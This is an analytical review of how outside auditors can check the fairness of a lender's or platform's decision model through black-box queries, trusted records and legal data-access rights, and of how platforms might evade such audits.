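Verma and colleagues call the bound exact for groups of equal size, but their proof counts changes in only one direction. In the example, an auditor who spent all 200 queries on refused women and approved men would limit how strongly the lender could favour women, but the lender could still refuse every woman and approve every man. The auditor does best by using 100 queries to limit changes in each direction, which still allows a gap of 0.8. The formula of Godinot and colleagues gives the same figure, since a range of 1.6 must extend at least 0.8 from zero on one side.

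By this count, an auditor who wants to rule out any later gap above 0.05 has to query 950 of the 1,000 applicants.

An audit also has to measure the current gap, which limits the auditor's choice of cases. Verma and colleagues derive a separate bound for audit sets with equal numbers from each group and a gap close to the lender's own. With a tolerance of 0.05, the bound in the example rises from 0.6 to 0.79. A set of cases that represents the applicants well blocks later changes less effectively than one chosen only to block them.

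### How much room real models have

These worst cases all involve models that can memorise thousands of separate decisions. Godinot and colleagues measured how much room for change more ordinary models leave. They tested linear models, perceptrons (also linear classifiers), decision trees and gradient-boosted trees, varying settings such as tree depth for 500 combinations in all. The data covered 395 students, 6,172 criminal defendants and 22,268 people in a census income dataset.

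For each combination, they drew random audit sets containing 10% of the people, then trained models to match the answers on those sets while making the gap as large or as small as possible. They also measured the family's flexibility as its ability to fit random labels.

The range grew with flexibility on all three datasets. On the census and student data, the range for the most flexible trees came close to the theoretical maximum. Linear models and perceptrons had very small ranges on the two larger datasets, whatever their settings, but larger ones on the student data, where even a simple model can fit much of a small sample. On the defendants' records, no model family could fit random labels well, and the ranges stayed further from the maximum. One possible reason is that many defendants have identical records, which no model can tell apart.

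In each family, Godinot and colleagues also looked at the settings that predicted best on new data. On the two larger datasets, these settings left a range near zero. A lender that simply wants an accurate model will therefore often have chosen one that is easy to audit. (The training procedure might have missed the most extreme models, so the true ranges could be somewhat larger.)

A lender that wants to be able to change its model after an audit can choose settings that make the model harder to audit. For each model family, Godinot and colleagues compared the best accuracy under the hardest-to-audit settings with the best accuracy under any settings. The difference was below 1% in every case except trees and linear models on the student data. They conclude that a platform can escape this kind of audit with little loss of accuracy, and that regulators need more than black-box access.

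The measurement does not support so strong a conclusion. The 1% is the accuracy a lender gives up by declaring a flexible family, and the lender can still serve an accurate model from that family. It would lose far more accuracy by serving one of the extreme models that make the range so large. Suppose 80% of the women and 40% of the men would repay, as in the earlier example of twenty applicants. A lender that refused every woman and approved every man outside the audit set would be wrong about 70% of those applicants.

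A limit on the lender's mistakes narrows the range of possible gaps even without an audit. With 500 women and 500 men, a model that made no mistakes would have a gap of 0.4. If the lender accepts at most 200 wrong decisions, these can move the gap by at most 200/500 in either direction, so the gap must lie between 0 and 0.8. This range has a width of 0.8 instead of 2, which is still far too wide for a regulator with a tolerance of 0.05, but it rules out any gap in favour of men. An auditor can use this argument only if they know roughly how many people in each group would repay and how many mistakes the lender would accept.

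In their experiments, Verma and colleagues searched for the most biased model that still matched the audit answers, using logistic regression and a small neural network. Here too, the gap consistently increased by less than their theoretical bounds allow. For logistic regression on the defendants' records, very little room to increase the gap remained after about 50 queries. Choosing cases near the model's decision boundary worked better than choosing at random, especially against the neural network.

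These results suggest that rules about model families could be useful. If the most accurate settings also leave little room for change after a passed audit, a regulator could require lenders to use such settings without much loss of accuracy. The regulator would still need a way to check compliance, because the answers to an audit of a few hundred cases can't prove which model family produced them.

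### Auditing without a known family

*Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu, 2024) presents a method that does not require knowing the family or reconstructing the model. Suppose every entry on the form is a yes or no, coded as 1 or −1, and approval and refusal are coded the same way. Any decision rule is then a weighted sum of a constant, each entry, the product of each pair of entries, and so on, with weights called Fourier coefficients. If all combinations of entries are equally common, the coefficient of the protected attribute alone equals the parity gap.

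To find the large coefficients without computing all of them, the auditor starts with every product in one bucket and splits it by whether a product includes a particular entry. The auditor uses queries to estimate the total squared weight in each half, discards any half below a threshold, and keeps splitting the rest until each bucket holds one product. The auditor then calculates the gap from the remaining coefficients.

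In tests on three datasets with three kinds of model, the method had a lower average error than random sampling in all nine combinations. For logistic regression on the student data, its error was 0.030, compared with 0.132 for random sampling. But the printed table gives the same pair of errors, 0.006 and 0.077, for three combinations, and repeats another pair for two more. This looks like a copying mistake and makes the comparison hard to rely on. In theory, the number of queries the method needs for parity grows with 1/ε², as it does for random sampling.

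Ajarra and colleagues also call their method manipulation-proof, but they mean something different by it. Their auditor identifies a very large set of models that share nearly the same gap, and the platform can switch to any of them without changing the result. Nothing keeps the platform inside that set. If its family can fit any labels, it can keep every audited answer and still choose a model with a very different gap, because the theorem of Godinot and colleagues holds for every way of choosing queries. (The two groups of researchers also use the abbreviation AFA for different things: here it stands for the Fourier method, and Godinot and colleagues use it for Yan and Zhang's practical algorithm.)

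### Updates that the platform announces

A set of models with the same gap is more useful when the platform tells the auditor what it intends to change. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) study a platform that announces which family of models its next one will come from. They argue that Yan and Zhang's condition is too strict for a business that has to update its model, because an audit set that prevents the gap from changing can also prevent almost any change to the model.

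Ajarra and Basu let the new model change its answers on audited applications as long as the gap stays the same. In a weak audit, the auditor has to find one model in the new family with the old gap, while a strong audit requires finding all of them. They prove that both are possible for any finite family, given enough samples, but not for every infinite family.

Suppose the lender has a gap of 0.02 and announces that it will move to an income cut-off. An auditor who knows the incomes and sexes of 1,000 representative applicants can compute the gap at each of the 1,001 possible cut-offs and list the cut-offs that give a gap between 0.01 and 0.03. The lender can choose any cut-off on the list. After the switch, the auditor can find which one it chose with about ten queries.

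This gives an honest lender much more freedom than a rule against changing any audited answer, but it depends on the lender announcing its updates and keeping to the announced family. Even if the gap stays the same, the new cut-off may refuse many people whom the old model approved. And if the old gap was 0.20, updates on the approved list would keep it at 0.20.

### Repeating the audit

The simplest response to a changing model is to audit it again with new applications. Each audit measures the gap of the model in use at the time, and the auditor doesn't need to know the family or the old answers. Verma and colleagues leave repeated audits and monitoring after deployment to future work, so their bounds apply only to a single certificate.

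Repeated audits help more when the lender doesn't know when the auditor is coming. A lender that expects an audit every January can use a fair model that month and a different one for the rest of the year, and still answer every audit truthfully. If the audits were unannounced and went through the ordinary application form, the lender would have to be fair all year to be sure of passing. Unannounced audits must still be frequent, because a lender that switches models the day after an annual audit can apply the new one to up to a year of applicants before anyone measures the new gap.

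Frequent audits also produce more false alarms. A fair lender that faces twelve separate monthly tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 46% chance of failing at least one during the year. The auditor can avoid this by running one sequential test across all the months, such as the betting test of Chugg and colleagues. Each audit still needs about 9,600 queries for a margin of 0.02.

### Checking whether the model has changed

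Checking whether the model has changed may take fewer queries than measuring its gap again. Suppose the auditor has a record of how the old model decided 300 random applications, and the current model decides all of them the same way. The auditor can then be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all decisions have changed. If the two groups are equally large, this means the gap has moved by less than two percentage points.

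In his thesis, Godinot looks to model fingerprinting for checks that take even less effort. Companies developed fingerprinting to recognise stolen copies of their models. A fingerprint is a record of a model's answers to selected inputs, and Godinot proposes a very simple one that uses only inputs the original model gets wrong. Separate models usually make different mistakes, but good models tend to agree on the right answers, so their agreement on those is weak evidence that they are the same model.

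If the model hasn't changed, its answers always match the record. If it has, the chance that a single query exposes the change is at least

(*d* − *e*′) / *e*

where *d* is the share of all inputs on which the two models disagree, *e* is the old model's error rate and *e*′ is the new one's. Suppose the old model was wrong 10% of the time, the new one is wrong 8% of the time, and they disagree on 12% of inputs. Each query on an old mistake then has at least a 40% chance of exposing the change, compared with 12% for a random query. For 95% confidence, the auditor needs at most 6 queries instead of 24.

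Godinot tested the idea on image classifiers, using two existing collections of original, copied and unrelated models. The simple fingerprint performed about as well as the best of the more complicated ones, and better on one set of flower photographs. He takes this partly as a sign that the collections are too easy, because telling a copy from an unrelated model is not very hard.

These results are less encouraging for auditors than for companies looking for stolen copies of their models. A company wants the fingerprint to survive small modifications, so that a thief can't escape detection by adjusting the model, but an auditor wants to notice small modifications if they affect one group more than another. The auditor also needs to know which of the old decisions were mistakes, which is hard in lending.

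The more serious difficulty is that a company can query its own original model at any time, but an auditor has only the answers collected before the change. The lender saw the auditor's queries, and if it kept a log, it can make the new model repeat every recorded answer so that the fingerprint matches. The check can therefore catch a lender that updates its model without thinking about the audit, but not one that plans around it. To catch a planned change, an auditor needs old decisions that the lender doesn't know the auditor has, or a cryptographic proof that ties each new decision to the audited model.

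## Comparing the audit interface with what users receive

Records of past decisions can show whether a model has changed, and current ones can show whether users get the same answers as the auditor. Outsiders have several times found that a platform's official data didn't match another record. The cases below concern social media data, not yes-or-no decisions about people, but they show how mismatches arise, how people notice them and how hard it is to establish intent.

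### Four documented mismatches

In February 2020, Facebook used the Social Science One programme to give academics data on how people interacted with links on its site. The data covered only about half of its US users (The New York Times, *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*, 2021). Fabio Giglietto of Urbino University discovered the error when the data didn't match Facebook's "Widely Viewed Content Report" (Tech Newsday, *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data*, 2021). By then, dozens of papers had relied on the data. Facebook apologised by email and on a conference call with 47 people (ETCentric, *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*, 2021).

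Facebook said it had accidentally left out users with no detectable political leanings. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated an earlier analysis with the corrected data, and the estimated share of clicks that went to fake news fell from 10% to 7%. The faulty data had made Facebook look worse than it was, which supports the company's account, because a company trying to mislead researchers would want to look better.

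The second case is an experiment that ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020, and compared Facebook's usual news feed with one in reverse chronological order. The published study reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the usual feed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Facebook made 63 temporary changes to the feed during the experiment to limit election misinformation, which the study didn't report. In a separate Facebook dataset covering about a year, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets dropped by about 24% around that time. They conclude that the changes may account for a considerable part of the reported difference, although the dates don't line up exactly and the two teams measured untrustworthiness differently.

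Facebook says in a memo that it discussed these measures publicly before and after Election Day, and describes them as blunt instruments for a crisis. Their stated purpose was to slow the spread of harmful posts. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could conceivably change its algorithm to look better while researchers are studying it, but they don't show that Facebook did so.

TikTok's Research API lets approved researchers retrieve data about videos and accounts. During the 2024 European Parliament elections, its share and view counts differed from those in the app. Tech Policy Press' *Researcher Data Access Under the DSA* finds that TikTok has since repaired the counts, and advises researchers to consider recollecting their data from March to July 2024. An audit also found that the API gave no data on some public videos. *TikTok's Research API* (2025) reports that TikTok appeared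 to fix these problems in September 2024, but it also found a further gap. According to AI Forensics' summary of the study, *Tiktok's Research API*, the API had no metadata for one in eight videos, although the researchers confirmed by scraping that the videos were public. The research group Cybersecurity for Democracy filed bug reports in October 2024 and had received no reply when it published *Issues with the TikTok Research API and its effect on researchers*. None of these publications shows that the problems were intentional.

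Some gaps come from the platforms' published rules. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) recorded every post that two test accounts received, then looked for those posts through the research interfaces. They found about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. For much of the study, Meta, which owns Instagram, gave researchers full access only to accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and that rule alone excluded 49% of the Instagram posts. Meta has since lowered the minimum to 100 followers, which would exclude about 2.5% of them.

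The evidence of intent is strongest for Meta's ad library in Japan, where the company ran the same searches for scam advertisements as regulators and deleted what it found. *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* (Horwitz, 2025), a collection of Reuters stories, quotes internal documents in which staff wanted such advertisements to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Staff repeated the searches and deletions until they found no scams for four days in a row. Meta then compiled keyword lists for other countries. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that the practice was not misleading because the company was removing the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. The deletions did remove real scams, but the documents show that Meta also wanted regulators' searches to appear free of them.

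Comparing the official data with users' records from the same moment could have exposed the errors in the Social Science One and TikTok data. It would not have exposed the other two problems. Facebook's users did receive the altered feed during the election, so only a record covering a longer period could show the change. In Japan, Meta deleted the scams from both the ad library and the platform, so the two matched. Regulators would have needed a random sample of the advertisements people saw to notice that other scams were still running.

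### Why one source is not enough

If an audit interface approves 60% of women and 60% of men, the lender may be approving real applicants at the same rates, or it may be approving only 40% of men in practice. An auditor can't determine which by sending more queries to the same interface. Private labelled cases can make one explanation less plausible, but they contain no information about the lender's actual decisions.

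Auditors can detect errors in the data a platform gives them by comparing it with a second record. In the Social Science One case, the second record also came from Facebook, and the comparison exposed an accidental error. To catch deliberate deception, auditors need a second record from a trusted source, because a platform that controls both records can make them agree.

### Counting disagreements

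Trusted records rarely match the audit interface field for field, so even an honest platform will seem to disagree with itself now and then. In the March 2026 version of their work on imperfect sources, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues describe a test that allows for this:

1. The auditor sends applications to the audit interface and compares the two groups' approval rates.
2. The auditor collects decisions from the trusted source, such as applicants' letters.
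3. For each of these decisions, the auditor works out which audit query it corresponds to and what the audit interface should have answered. This translation is the mapping.
4. The auditor counts the cases in which the interface's answer differs from the mapped one.
5. The platform fails on fairness if one group's approval rate is below 80% of the other's. It fails on honesty if there are more disagreements than errors in the mapping would plausibly produce.

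The audit form might ask for the applicant's sex, for example, while the letter gives only a name, so the auditor has to guess. Let *p* be the probability that the mapping is right when the platform is honest, and let *q* = 1 − *p*. Among *n* checks, an honest platform produces *nq* disagreements on average. If the platform has altered a share γ of the answers, the probability of a disagreement on each check becomes

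*q*(γ) = γ*p* + (1 − γ)*q*

The first term is the probability that the platform altered the answer and the mapping is right. The second is the probability that the platform did not alter the answer and the mapping is wrong.

Suppose the auditor has 127 letters and a mapping that is right 94.2% of the time. If the lender is honest, the auditor expects about 7 disagreements (127 × 0.058). If the lender has altered 5% of its answers, the probability of a disagreement rises to 0.102 (0.05 × 0.942 + 0.95 × 0.058), and the auditor expects about 13.

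The actual number varies by chance, so the auditor needs a limit that an honest lender will rarely reach. With a limit of 13, an honest lender fails 3.3% of the time. With a limit of 12, it fails 6.6% of the time, which is more than the 5% that the test is supposed to allow. (The verdict rule that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues print would use 12, but their formula for the detection rate assumes 13.)

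| Share of answers altered | Expected disagreements | Chance of 13 or more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3% |
| 5% | 13.0 | 54% |
| 10% | 18.6 | 94% |

A lender that altered 5% of its answers would escape detection almost half the time. With 500 letters, the auditor would catch it about 97% of the time.

The accuracy of the mapping matters just as much. If the mapping is perfect, a single disagreement is enough to fail the lender, and an auditor with 127 letters would almost always detect alterations to 5% of the answers. If the mapping is right only 80% of the time, even an honest lender would produce about 25 disagreements, and the auditor would detect the same alterations only 18% of the time.

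The auditor may be able to avoid some of this noise. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues compare whole records, so a wrong guess about someone's sex counts as a disagreement even if the two decisions match. An auditor who already knows which letter belongs to which audit answer could compare the decisions alone. A wrong guess would then matter only if it changed the model's decision, which should happen less often than wrong guesses do.

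### How many answers an unfair lender has to change

Whether 127 letters are enough depends on how many answers a lender would need to alter to pass the fairness test. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues give a formula for this, which they call the auditor's blind spot:

γ₀ = *z*σ / [√*N* (τ − 1/*Y*)]

Here *z*σ/√*N* is the margin of error, τ is the 80% threshold and *Y* is the approval rate of the better-off group. Since *Y* can't exceed 1, 1/*Y* is at least 1, and the formula always gives a negative share. The mistake is in the appendix, where the proof replaces the served model's ratio of approval rates with τ, the highest value an unfair model could have. This substitution leaves the lender with no unfairness to hide. The paper's rule for choosing the number of checks uses the same formula, so an auditor can't rely on that rule either.

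Keeping the served model's real ratio, ρ, gives a usable result. If the lender reports a share *s* of the worse-off group's refusals as approvals, the ratio that the auditor sees is ρ(1 − *s*) + *s*/*Y*. Ignoring sampling error, the lender reaches the threshold when

*s* = (τ − ρ) / (1/*Y* − ρ)

The lender in the running example approves 60% of women and 40% of men, so ρ is 0.67, *Y* is 0.6 and *s* is 0.13. It would have to change its answers from refusal to approval for 8% of all men to raise their apparent approval rate to 48%, which is 80% of the women's rate.

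If half the applicants are men, the lender has altered only 4% of all answers, and checking 127 letters drawn from all applicants would detect this 41% of the time. Checking 127 letters from men alone would detect it 85% of the time, so it helps to concentrate the checks on the group that seems to be worse off. The auditor should still check some letters from women, because the lender could also narrow the gap by reporting fewer approvals for women.

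A lender only slightly below the threshold has to alter fewer answers to pass the audit. If it approved 45% of men instead of 40%, it would have to alter 1.5% of all answers, and an auditor who checked 127 letters drawn from all applicants would detect this 12% of the time.

### Simulated audits on the Adult data

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tried the method on the Adult census data. Their served model was a logistic regression that predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000, and it gave women favourable answers at 24% of the men's rate. To simulate a dishonest platform, they changed refusals to favourable answers for about 32% of the refused women, which raised the ratio above 80%. With 127 of the 750 queries used as checks, the test detected the alterations 70% of the time.

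The 32% is easy to misread because the paper uses the same symbol for the share of refused women and the share of all checks. If the platform had altered its answers in 32% of all checks, the auditor could expect about 43 disagreements and would almost certainly notice. Under the formula, a 70% detection rate corresponds to altered answers in only about 6% of the checks.

The mapping inferred each person's sex from a first name. The Adult data contain no names, so the researchers assigned them at random from the ten most common girls' names and ten most common boys' names in France in 2024. The mapping classified names ending in *a*, *e* or *i* as female, chose at random for those ending in *h* or *y*, and classified the rest as male. It was right 94.2% of the time, but Romy and Noah were the only two of the twenty names it could get wrong. It would classify Pierre and Antoine as female,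 so an auditor with real French applicants should expect a higher error rate.

More checks improved detection but left fewer queries for measuring fairness. The researchers report one setting in which they caught the platform every time. They give inconsistent figures for the number of checks in that setting, about 340 in one case and 90% of the budget, which would be 675, in the other. The margin of error on the ratio of approval rates was 57 percentage points, far too wide for an auditor to tell whether the ratio was above 80%.

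The detection rate also depended on how the platform altered its answers, ranging from 37% to 80% across four methods. Two of the methods have the same written definition but different detection rates, 70% and 80%, which suggests that the figures are rather imprecise. On records of criminal defendants, the served model's ratio was close to zero, so the platform had to alter a large share of its answers to hide the unfairness, and the test caught it almost every time.

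### Who measures the mapping's error rate

The limit of 13 disagreements depends on knowing that the mapping is wrong 5.8% of the time. Suppose the auditor relies on the lender for that figure, and the lender reports 10.2%. The auditor would then expect 13 disagreements from an honest lender and would raise the limit to 20. A lender that had altered 5% of its answers would reach 20 only about 3% of the time, no more often than an honest lender reaches the correct limit of 13. Adding letters wouldn't help, because the number of disagreements the auditor expects would rise in proportion.

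Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore argue that the platform must never supply or influence this error rate, and compare this requirement to the independence of financial auditors. The auditor can instead estimate the rate from a census or a survey, for example by testing the name rule on people whose sex is on record.

An independent estimate can still be wrong. If the auditor assumes an error rate of 5.8% but the rate among this lender's applicants is 8%, an honest lender will reach 13 disagreements about 22% of the time. The auditor should measure the error rate on people who resemble the applicants and allow for uncertainty in the estimate. The test also treats mapping errors as independent of each other. If many of the letters come from one branch that recorded dates wrongly, the errors will cluster, and an honest lender may fail more often than calculated.

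### Where trusted records come from

The platform's ordinary user interface can serve as a trusted source as long as the platform doesn't recognise the auditor there and treat them differently. Auditors can collect what users see by scraping public pages, asking users to donate their records, or running test accounts.

Scraping, the automatic collection of data from web pages, has an uncertain legal position even where the data are public, and platforms' terms for researchers sometimes prohibit it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give researchers access to public data, but this legal right is separate from what researchers can collect on their own. In *Elections* (2025), a Romanian report on online campaigning, Expert Forum asks the EU to state explicitly that scraping is compatible with the Act's provision on access to public data.

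Garcia Bourrée and colleagues treat social media as the easy case for their test because a post should be the same in the research interface and on the website. They therefore assume a perfect mapping between the two and take any discrepancy as a sign of intentional manipulation. Bekavac and Mayer's measurements suggest this is too strict. Within weeks, 18% to 23% of the TikTok posts their test account had received were no longer available, because users had deleted them or made them private, or moderators had removed them. Anyone who compares old scraped posts with current API results will find many such discrepancies even on an honest platform.

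The losses also varied by subject. At the last check, 54% of the political posts were still online, compared with 79% of the others. An auditor who measured the loss rate across all posts and then checked only political ones would expect too few disagreements and might accuse an honest platform. Recording posts when users see them reduces the problem, although new videos can take up to 48 hours to appear in the API, according to TikTok's documentation.

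Donated records suit lending better than scraped ones, because loan decisions are private. The donors will not be a random sample, because people who suspect unfair treatment are more likely to send in their letters. This matters less for the honesty test than for estimating the gap, because the auditor tests honesty by comparing two answers to the same application. But if only city dwellers donate letters, the auditor can't detect altered answers about people in the countryside. The letters also have to be recent enough to come from the current model. An auditor can include the donated applications in the audit set as known-answer checks, an approach that Godinot and colleagues develop further.

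Test accounts give the auditor more control. They capture each post as the platform displays it, before anyone can delete it, and they involve no real person's data. Bekavac and Mayer's accounts spent more than 200 hours scrolling and collected over 4,000 posts, but the researchers had set the accounts up to interact mainly with political content, so the results can't represent what most users see. Test accounts also need no approval from the platform. TikTok refused API access to KInIT, a Slovak research institute, citing a requirement that wasn't in the published criteria. The institute's *When Research APIs Close the Door* then proposed auditing with test accounts.

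Comparing the audit interface with what users receive is harder for personalised systems. *WhichTok?* (2026) notes that TikTok's API works independently of user accounts. An auditor can therefore use it to check whether a video exists and how many views it has, but not to find out why a particular person saw it. A loan model is simpler, because one application should get one decision. However, an invented applicant has no credit history, and false statements on a loan form can be illegal. Decision letters donated by real applicants are probably the most practical source for an audit of the lender.

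### When some auditors work for the platform

When a trusted source depends on letters from many contributors, the auditor should confirm that the letters are genuine before counting them, because six forged letters could raise an honest lender's expected number of disagreements from 7 to 13.

*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* studies a similar problem, in which several auditors pool their results and some of them secretly work for the platform. Auditors may want to pool results because a single hospital, employer or charity may have only a small and unusual set of cases. In a simulation with 20 honest auditors, the researchers used a language model to classify online comments as toxic or harmless. When all the auditors had similar comments, the middle 90% of their estimated gaps spanned 0.14. When their comments were very different, that range grew to 1.81, and many estimates had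 the wrong sign.

Auditors can avoid this by adding up their counts instead of averaging their estimates. Each auditor reports how many cases it submitted from each group and how many of those got a favourable decision, without having to share the cases. The totals give the same gap between groups as a single audit of all the cases.

Nobody can verify the counts, so a dishonest auditor can hide a gap. Suppose honest auditors submit applications from 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and the lender approves 600 of the women and 400 of the men. If a dishonest auditor then reports 500 approvals from 500 men, the men's approval rate rises to 900 out of 1,500, or 60%, the same as the women's. The report isn't obviously false, since an honest auditor might have only men's applications. In the simulation, the true gap was −0.23, and two dishonest auditors among 22 were enough to make the model appear fair.

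A common defence is to discard reports that differ from the majority, but this also excludes honest auditors with unusual cases. The researchers' method, AUDITOPUS, instead compares each auditor's reports with their earlier ones. Each auditor makes a fixed number of queries per round. Honest auditors draw at random from the same set of cases each round, so their approval rates stay fairly steady. Dishonest auditors who keep adjusting their reports to cancel out everyone else's will be less consistent, so the other auditors give their reports less weight.

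With 23% of the auditors dishonest, the error in the estimated gap stayed between 0.02 and 0.05, while methods that discard outliers had errors of up to 0.26. Even with 49% dishonest, no moderately or very unfair model passed. Models close to the tolerance were harder to judge, because a small error can change the verdict.

These results hold only if the honest auditors' cases together represent the platform's users, the organisers approve every participant so that nobody can join under many names, and the dishonest auditors do not coordinate. The last condition seems optimistic if the dishonest auditors all work for the same platform. Comparing reports over time is less useful against an auditor whose false reports never change, although the fixed number of queries limits how much each auditor can shift the result.

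AUDITOPUS also assumes that the platform can't distinguish audit queries from ordinary traffic and answers both in the same way. If the lender recognises the auditors, it could answer them with a different model from the one it uses for applicants. The auditors would then measure the wrong model even if they reported their counts truthfully, so they would also need to compare the lender's answers with the letters its applicants receive.

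## What access auditors get and what more access would add

Loan applicants can give auditors their decision letters without the lender's permission. For most other evidence, auditors depend on what the law requires platforms to disclose or what platforms choose to offer. Few laws give outsiders a right to examine a system, and those that do differ in who qualifies and what they can examine.

| Law | Who gets access | What they may see | Fairness claim this could support |
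|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40(12) | Researchers without commercial interests | Public posts and accounts on the largest platforms | Groups of public accounts differ in reach or engagement |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40(4) | Vetted researchers at research institutions | Internal data for an approved project | The platform's recorded decisions show a gap, if the records also show people's groups |
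| EU AI Act | Public authorities | Documentation and datasets of high-risk systems, and source code as a last resort | The system shows a gap in the authority's own tests |
| New York City Local Law 144 | An independent auditor, with a published summary for everyone else | Data on whom a hiring tool selected or how it scored them | Selection rates in that data differ by a stated ratio |

None of these laws lets an outside researcher query a lender's model. The researcher still needs the lender's consent or has to use the ordinary application form.

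### Researchers' rights under the Digital Services Act

The strictest rules of the Digital Services Act apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. In August 2026 the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to this group, classing ChatGPT as a search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Few lenders are large enough to be covered, but a social network that moderates posts or distributes job advertisements may be.

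For public data, researchers apply to the platform itself, which decides whether they qualify. For internal data, they go through a regulator. Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Data Standoff*, set out the procedure:

1. The researcher applies to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator, either at home or in the country where the platform has its EU base.
2. The regulator in the platform's country, which alone has jurisdiction, assesses the application. If it agrees, it sends the platform a reasoned request that specifies how to provide the data.
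3. The platform grants the request or asks the regulator to amend it.
4. After mediation, if there is any, the researcher gets the data.

According to guidance from the European Commission (2025), applicants must belong to a research institution, be able to keep the data secure, ask only for what the project needs and publish the results free of charge. The project must also concern a "systemic risk" in the EU or a platform's efforts to reduce one. These risks include harm to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, so a fairness audit can qualify.

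Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports from a September keynote by Katrin Weller, of the German research institute GESIS, that regulators had not yet approved any application for internal data through this route. Most applications go to Ireland, where many of the platforms have their EU base. In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), one group of researchers reports that the Irish regulator took about 80 working days to reject its request for TikTok data, and found fault on five of seven counts. Among other things, the regulator said the applicants had not sufficiently proved their independence from commercial interests or justified the data and periods they asked for.

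Requesting data from a platform is hard because researchers have to specify data they have never seen. Goanta and colleagues call this a standoff. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether a platform removes posts by women more often than posts by men has to ask for the removal records and for something that indicates each author's sex, without knowing whether the platform stores either in a usable form.

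An approved request could still be very valuable for measuring fairness, because an auditor with the full record of removals and each author's group could calculate the gap in removals between groups of real users, without sampling error or invented posts. It would be less useful for checking the platform's honesty, since the platform would supply the record.

The Act also requires a yearly outside audit of each of these platforms. Firms such as KPMG, EY and Deloitte do these audits (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025, *Doing Audits Right?*). The auditors check whether a platform has met its legal duties, which include assessing and reducing systemic risks. A platform could therefore pass because it has a sound procedure for assessing discrimination, even if no one has published its parity gap.

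The Commission has begun enforcing the rules on researcher access. It fined X €120 million, partly for giving researchers too little access to public data. It also reached preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta over burdensome procedures and incomplete or unreliable data, as Bekavac and Mayer recount. These findings precede any final decision, which can carry a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the Act, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). Meta has settled a matter separate from researcher access, with commitments on how users report illegal content and contest moderation decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA*.

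### Authorities under the AI Act and auditors in New York

The EU AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with systems that screen job applicants. It gives public authorities the strongest access. Market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, can demand a system's documentation and its training, validation and test data. They can ask for source code if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted the other methods. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request the documentation and, if that isn't enough, ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system.

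Such a test could measure the lender's gap on cases the authority chooses. But nobody outside the company has to run one before the lender starts using the system, because the provider of a credit-scoring system assesses its own compliance. Researchers and refused applicants get no right to the data or the code. Under the Act's original timetable, these rules would apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

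New York City's Local Law 144 is narrower but requires a fairness figure. Since July 2023 the city has enforced it against employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. The tool must have had an independent bias audit within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary. The auditor calculates the ratio of selection rates used in the four-fifths rule, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer with a ratio of 0.67 could publish it and keep using the tool.

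The auditor usually works from records that the employer or the tool's vendor supplies. If those records are incomplete, the auditor might have no way to notice that the resulting ratio is wrong. If the tool produces scores, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% of scorers could therefore publish a ratio near one while interviewing hardly any women.

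Outsiders also can't easily tell which employers are complying. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had student investigators check 391 employers and found 18 published audit reports. Employers without a report may still have been complying, because the law applies only if a tool replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or has ignored the law.

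### What the research interfaces leave out

Most researchers who study platforms under the Digital Services Act use the interfaces for public data. These interfaces omit some posts, such as those excluded by Instagram's follower thresholds, but the missing posts are only part of the problem for a fairness audit.

Bekavac and Mayer also compared the information attached to each post. Instagram sent 236 fields to the browser for a single post, and Meta's research interface returned 100 of them. For TikTok, they cite a July 2023 comparison in which the interface returned 32 fields and the website 186. Many of the missing fields are probably useless to an auditor. Others, judging by their names, record whether the platform attached a warning to a post, restricted sharing or showed it to fewer people. Without these fields, an auditor can't compute the parity gap, which is the difference between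 groups in how often the platform makes such decisions.

Auditors also have difficulty measuring removals when they can see only the posts that remain. Sekwenz and colleagues distinguish samples drawn before moderation from samples drawn afterwards. Suppose two groups of users each write 1,000 posts, and the platform removes 200 from one group and 100 from the other. An interface that returns only surviving posts shows 800 and 900. The auditor can't tell whether the platform removed more posts from the first group or whether that group wrote fewer. With a record of posts from before moderation, the auditor could count how many were removed from each group.

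The terms of use make it harder to fill these gaps from other sources. TikTok requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete whatever the interface no longer returns, and Meta distributes lists of posts to delete. An auditor who complies loses the evidence that a removed post existed. Meta also requires written approval to link its data to outside sources, and TikTok prohibits combining its data with other information about individual users. These restrictions seriously hinder measuring fairness, because posts rarely state the author's sex or race and the auditor usually has to get that information from another source.

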